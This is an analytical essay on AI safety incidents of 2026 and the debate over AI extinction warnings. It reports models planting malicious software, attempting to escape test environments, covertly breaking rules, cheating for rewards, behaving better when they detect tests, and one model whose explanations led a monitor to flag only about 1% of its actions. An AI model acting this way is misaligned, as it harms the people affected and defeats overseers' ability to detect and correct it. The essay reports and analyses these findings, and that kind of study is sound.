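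The incidents also happened while companies were still testing whether the models were safe to release, before the stage at which Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to decide how much power a system should have. Supporters of the "normal technology" view can reply that companies should treat a test as deployment and protect it accordingly, and that AI can also help defenders find and fix flaws before an attacker does. Both replies are sensible, but they make control a continuing contest between AI that attacks systems and AI that protects them, which is less secure than a bank's decision to withhold access.

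### What alignment training has achieved

Developers increasingly train models on written principles and on situations that test whether a model will respect a limit. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues taught two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against secretly working around people's wishes. Covert rule-breaking in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. The improvement may be smaller in ordinary use, because the trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested, and this made them behave better.

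Anthropic has evidence from its own mistake with Mythos 5. In one type of training exercise, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. Early versions of these exercises were ready when the company trained Mythos 5, but it suspected that they made the model lazy, so it trained one model with them and one without. Employees found the model trained without them more usable, and the company released that one.

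Anthropic now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake. Its researchers later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on a wider range of alignment exercises. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average was about 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 in the released Mythos 5, and 2.8 in the copy with the extra training. This shows that the training helps, and that a company worried about AI risk had preferred a more convenient product when the evidence was unclear.

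Anthropic then built simulations based on the summer's incidents and ran its models in them. The first column of figures shows how often a model did something severely harmful in a security exercise, such as planting malicious software. The second shows how often a model tried to escape its test environment while doing other technical work.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
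|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempted escapes have clearly become rarer, but the trend in harmful actions is much less encouraging. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5, the comparison Anthropic stresses, but worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The company warns against ranking the models too precisely. Its testing software was built to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than in normal use. The two newest models did severe harm only after stating, correctly, that the situation was fake.

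Models can also behave worse because of what developers reward in training. In Anthropic's tests, a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while no released model did. OpenAI also found in its own records that agents probed the limits of their environment more and more often during a training run that contributed to the model behind its incident, and that the training reinforced this probing.

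### Whether present methods will work on stronger systems

These results give some grounds for optimism. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1, models became more capable while their rate of escape attempts fell from 56% to almost zero, so more capable models do not have to behave worse. Anthropic thinks current training methods can probably fix the particular faults it found, but it calls aligning extremely powerful future models an unsolved technical problem.

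Developers can only test for failures they think of. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 could behave this badly, because nobody had tried a security exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. The company has added such a test, but it expects checking to get harder because stronger models may recognize tests and behave well only during them, or may do things too complicated to simulate.

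A model's explanations could also weaken monitoring. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the records of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's explanation that nothing was real. When researchers removed the explanations and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. This also matters for Ng's second step, which relies on other AI systems to notice a rogue one.

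A model that attempts harm less often can still be more dangerous if it is harder to catch, so a falling rate of bad behavior in tests cannot by itself settle whether models are under control. In a hypothetical case, a model attempts something harmful in one of every 1,000 tasks, and monitors stop 99% of those attempts. Over 10 million tasks, it makes 10,000 attempts, and 100 succeed. If its successor makes a tenth as many attempts but gets past the monitors half the time, 500 of its 1,000 attempts succeed.

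Brooks expected weaker machines to fail first and give people time to adapt, and the summer of 2026 fit that expectation. The failures were visible and limited, and companies responded by pausing some training and adding monitors. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But it had seen signs of trouble in May and carried on. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

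## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and the charge of hype

The summer's incidents also alarmed people inside the AI companies. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." His post had 150 million views within about two days. Andrew Ng and other skeptics replied that such warnings were hype.

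### What Coxon and his colleagues said

Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes him as expecting "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power.

Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were racing to be first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He no longer found their argument that a careful developer should build first good enough.

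He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also said private companies should not make such a decision alone. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners.

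Two of his former colleagues publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get such a plan. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team and was writing in a personal capacity, said employees were more concerned the more senior they were.

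Little of this was new. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow automated AI development, and other researchers had resigned with similar warnings. But most of the earlier resignations had been aimed at OpenAI, and Nolan notes that Anthropic had largely avoided them. It was also unusual for current employees to confirm what a departing one had said.

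A week later, the writer M. G. Siegler was getting constant messages about it from his family (Siegler, 2026, *AI's "No Fate" Future*). President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*).

Coxon generalized too broadly about what "the people building AI" believe. *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks* (Linford, 2026) summarizes a BBC report in which unnamed staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind called the warnings vague because they did not describe a concrete path to extinction. That is a serious criticism regardless of anyone's motives.

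### Ng's reply

On 17 September Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". According to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026), he said that the industry had stoked such fears earlier in the AI boom to win publicity and shape regulation, and was doing so again. The Next Web's own reporting found that people were imitating Coxon's post, with no sign of a coordinated campaign.

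Calling an idea science fiction does not show that it is false. Hawking and his co-authors wrote their 2014 article partly because they expected that response. Coxon told Axios that AI models detecting when they are being tested had also once been science fiction, and was now "just a daily fact" of working with them. But one science fiction prediction coming true does not make the others likely.

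Ng's argument about motives has more substance, and he has been making it since 2023. In his statement to the Senate forum that year, Ng named three groups that gain from fear of AI:

- **Large companies** want rules, such as licensing, that make it hard for new competitors to enter the market.
- **Non-profits** can raise money to fight dangers they have invented.
- **Individuals** gain attention, which brings speaking fees and other benefits.

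Ng allowed that some people who spread the fear were sincere. A year later, he tried to explain how a well-informed person might come to exaggerate. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his weekly newsletter, The Batch, describes people who make mild statements about danger, receive attention or praise for them, and become more alarmist. They then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said, which psychologists call commitment and consistency bias. Ng also added motives to his list, such as making a technology sound valuable to investors by saying it could destroy the world, and presenting one's own company as the safe alternative to dangerous rivals.

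The psychological account is plausible, but it applies to skeptics too. Ng has publicly dismissed the danger since 2015 to an audience that largely agrees with him, so he also gets praise for his position and would find it awkward to abandon. Bill Gates, by contrast, became more worried after years of playing down the urgency, a change that consistency bias would have discouraged.

By early 2026 Ng thought his side had won the argument. He wrote in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that the AI community had "beat it back", and in *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market* that fears of extinction had lost their influence. The response to Coxon's post suggests he misjudged the public mood.

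In another 2026 letter in The Batch, Ng called AI's ability to find security flaws a legitimate risk and supported a White House order on it, but he worried that lobbyists would now have a real danger to exploit. As an example of overreaction, he cited US states that require hundreds of hours of training to braid hair for money because of a tiny risk of spreading lice. This shows that governments can overreact to small risks, but it doesn't show that the risk of losing control of AI is small.

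His tone on AI's growth has also changed. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he told a conference in August that people have an enormous amount of context from decades of experience, and that he saw no plausible way for AI to close that gap "for many decades". His forecast is still confident, but in 2015 he spoke of hundreds or thousands of years before AI might turn evil.

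### How Jordan, Marcus and Ball differ from Ng

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and emeritus professor at Berkeley, is the harshest about motives. In an interview with the French newspaper Libération (Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He doesn't mind people discussing it, but thinks making it the main way of talking about AI is very harmful. He thinks the young employees who resign are naive, know they will attract attention and enjoy feeling virtuous.

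Jordan also objected to the reasoning of Geoffrey Hinton, who shares Coxon's fear. As Jordan describes it, Hinton believes that people have worked out how the brain learns, can reproduce it in silicon and can make as many copies as they like. He thinks that if the copies pooled what they learned, their abilities would grow explosively. Jordan said none of these steps was credible. The first step is open to doubt, but developers already run thousands of copies of a model at once, and OpenAI's agents shared what they found while breaking into Hugging Face. It is much harder to know whether pooling leads to explosive growth.

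Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, accepts that many of the dangers are real. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that he signed the call for a pause in 2023 but not the statement on extinction that followed. In the same interview, carried by Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he imagined people using AI to cause chaos in financial markets, the victims blaming the wrong country, and the dispute escalating into nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he said. He later rejected the 2030 deadline: "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030."

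Someone could agree with that sentence and still share Hubinger's fear. Coxon wrote that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. If Hubinger's 10% is spread evenly over ten years, the chance is about 1% a year, or roughly 4% by the end of 2030. Someone with this view would be about 96% sure that Marcus will turn out to be right.

The science writer Philip Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but he complains in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) that hardly anyone questioned them properly. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack, which had been publicly reported. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger reached his number, which Ball thinks was "plucked out of thin air".

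Ball is right that working at Anthropic doesn't make someone an expert on human extinction. But insiders know things outsiders can't, such as what their colleagues believe and how much pressure they are under, and these were the main subjects of Coxon's post. Hubinger is guessing at the probability of extinction, as Ng was when he put it at one in ten million.

### What a motive can show

Someone's motive for making a claim can weaken their word as evidence, but it can't make the claim false. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance (an invented figure) that AI is as dangerous as Coxon fears, and then hears an insider's warning. How much the warning should change their mind depends on how likely the insider would have been to give it if the danger were not real.

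| Insider | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Chance the danger is real, given the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has little to gain | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Has something to gain | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Would be as likely to warn either way | 60% | 60% | 10% |

In the last row, the warning gives no evidence of danger, so the person's estimate stays at 10%. Even if Ng could prove that every warning was a publicity stunt, he would only show that people should ignore the warnings. To show that the danger is tiny, he needs a separate argument, such as his estimate for the Senate, and that argument has its own problems.

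Ng accepts much of this. In his 2024 letter, he wrote that anyone's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance "ultimately carry the most weight".

The same skepticism applies to people who say there is little to fear. Ng runs AI Fund, which starts and invests in AI companies, and he sells courses to people who want to work in AI. Strict rules on models could make both businesses less profitable. Jensen Huang joked in 2025 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". Huang runs the company that sells most of the chips used for AI. Jordan works for a French public research institute and Ball is a journalist, so their doubts would be much harder to explain by financial interest.

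Money doesn't explain all of the concern either. Good and Hawking had no AI products to sell. Russell and Bengio are academics, and a researcher who gives a high estimate of the risk in an AI Impacts survey gets no publicity for it. MIRI is the kind of non-profit Ng had in mind, yet in 2020 it announced that its research program had largely failed, which was unlikely to attract donors.

### What Coxon stood to gain

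Jordan said that people who resign claim to be giving up money but already have their stock options. That is only partly true of Coxon. He left Anthropic with no shares because he had been there four months and employees must stay six to own any. But he still owns shares in OpenAI, which Nolan says is preparing to go public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion.

If fear makes AI companies look more valuable, Coxon could profit from his OpenAI shares. But he accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, which could just as easily bring lawsuits and stricter rules. He did gain attention, so that may have been a motive.

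The timing was awkward for Anthropic, which had filed confidentially in June for a stock market listing and reportedly hoped to complete it as early as mid-October. The Daily Wire, a conservative American site, nevertheless called the resignation an "op" meant to bring about more regulation, while admitting that it looked like self-sabotage. Jordan suggested that a listed company could excuse missed financial targets by telling shareholders that it was busy saving humanity.

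Explanations like these are hard to test. If a company's praise for its product and its staff's warnings that the product might kill everyone are both marketing, then nothing anyone at the company says could count against the theory. The companies' requests to governments are better evidence.

### What the companies lobbied for

Ng's claim about regulation rests on a real economic effect. Suppose a new rule costs every AI developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that brings in $10 million. A large company might welcome such a rule because it would hurt smaller rivals more. To avoid this, Ng wants regulation to be stricter for products that reach more people.

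Some of the record supports him. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. In August 2026 Ng said that companies which had warned of extinction were lobbying against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These companies have a reason to oppose such models. Jordan expects many businesses to switch to Chinese open-weight models instead of paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

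But companies have often opposed rules based on fear of catastrophe. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB-1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. In his letter on the psychology of doom, Ng said a prominent backer of the bill had a conflict of interest. If large companies wanted strict safety rules to protect them from competition, the bill would have been a good opportunity to get them.

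The bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress is the clearest recent test of the charge of hype. Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Model evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

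A company trying to shut out rivals with burdensome rules would probably have asked for more than this bill does. The bill fits better with Hinton's remark at the August conference, where he shared a stage with Ng, that "all industries would like not to be regulated." In March, Ng had supported a White House plan to stop states from limiting AI development, so he and Anthropic even wanted something similar on state laws.

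The bill is still embarrassing for Anthropic. The company's head of alignment science sees more than a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, yet its bill would make the government wait to act until a catastrophe was imminent. A defender could say that Anthropic was proposing what Congress might pass. A critic could answer that a company that believed its own warnings would ask for more and let Congress weaken it.

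Publicizing the danger has also hurt Anthropic, since officials who believe a company's warnings may restrict its products. In June the White House used its national security powers to force two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide.

Jordan's charge that the industry's calls for regulation are "theater" fits part of the evidence. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Nine days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in favor of slowing down and of binding rules for every company. He could still be sincere, because a slowdown by OpenAI alone might only let others overtake it. OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some training after the summer's incidents, which delayed their work. Overall, the companies seem to want to look responsible while keeping their own obligations light. That position is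 self-interested, but it differs from the one Ng describes.

### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Ball lists fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse, copyright violations and faked political videos as dangers that urgently need laws. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who thinks extinction claims may be a convenient smokescreen for such harms, intended or not. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute made the same complaint in 2023, when she said that the letter calling for a pause distracted from the regulation needed "in the here and now". In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) also worries that people will overlook the damage AI could do to the economy and society.

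The online experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, the best available test, found that dramatic warnings did not distract the public from other worries about AI. Ng has cited another study, in which a British group tested which messages would alarm people about AI. Warnings of extinction largely failed, while messages about job loss and harm to children moved people to act. That study did not measure distraction, but a message that barely worries people is unlikely to distract them from their other worries. Both studies came before September 2026, when warnings of extinction reached a far larger audience.

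Some writers have used the warnings to draw attention to other harms. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI threatens many kinds of catastrophe whether or not it causes extinction, and asks why private companies have so much power over the future. Coxon's complaint that companies should not make these decisions alone raises the same question.

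Laws can also deal with both kinds of danger. Constantin points out that one paragraph of the European Union's AI Act lists disinformation and cyberattacks alongside loss of human control and models that copy themselves. Many precautions overlap too. A company that monitors its agents properly is more likely to catch one stealing data or trying to escape.

Ng's version of the complaint, that leaders have limited time, is harder to dismiss, because a paragraph in a law doesn't show how many hours officials spend on each danger. A better test would be to compare the number of legislative hearings and bills on fraud, faked videos and job loss before and after September 2026.
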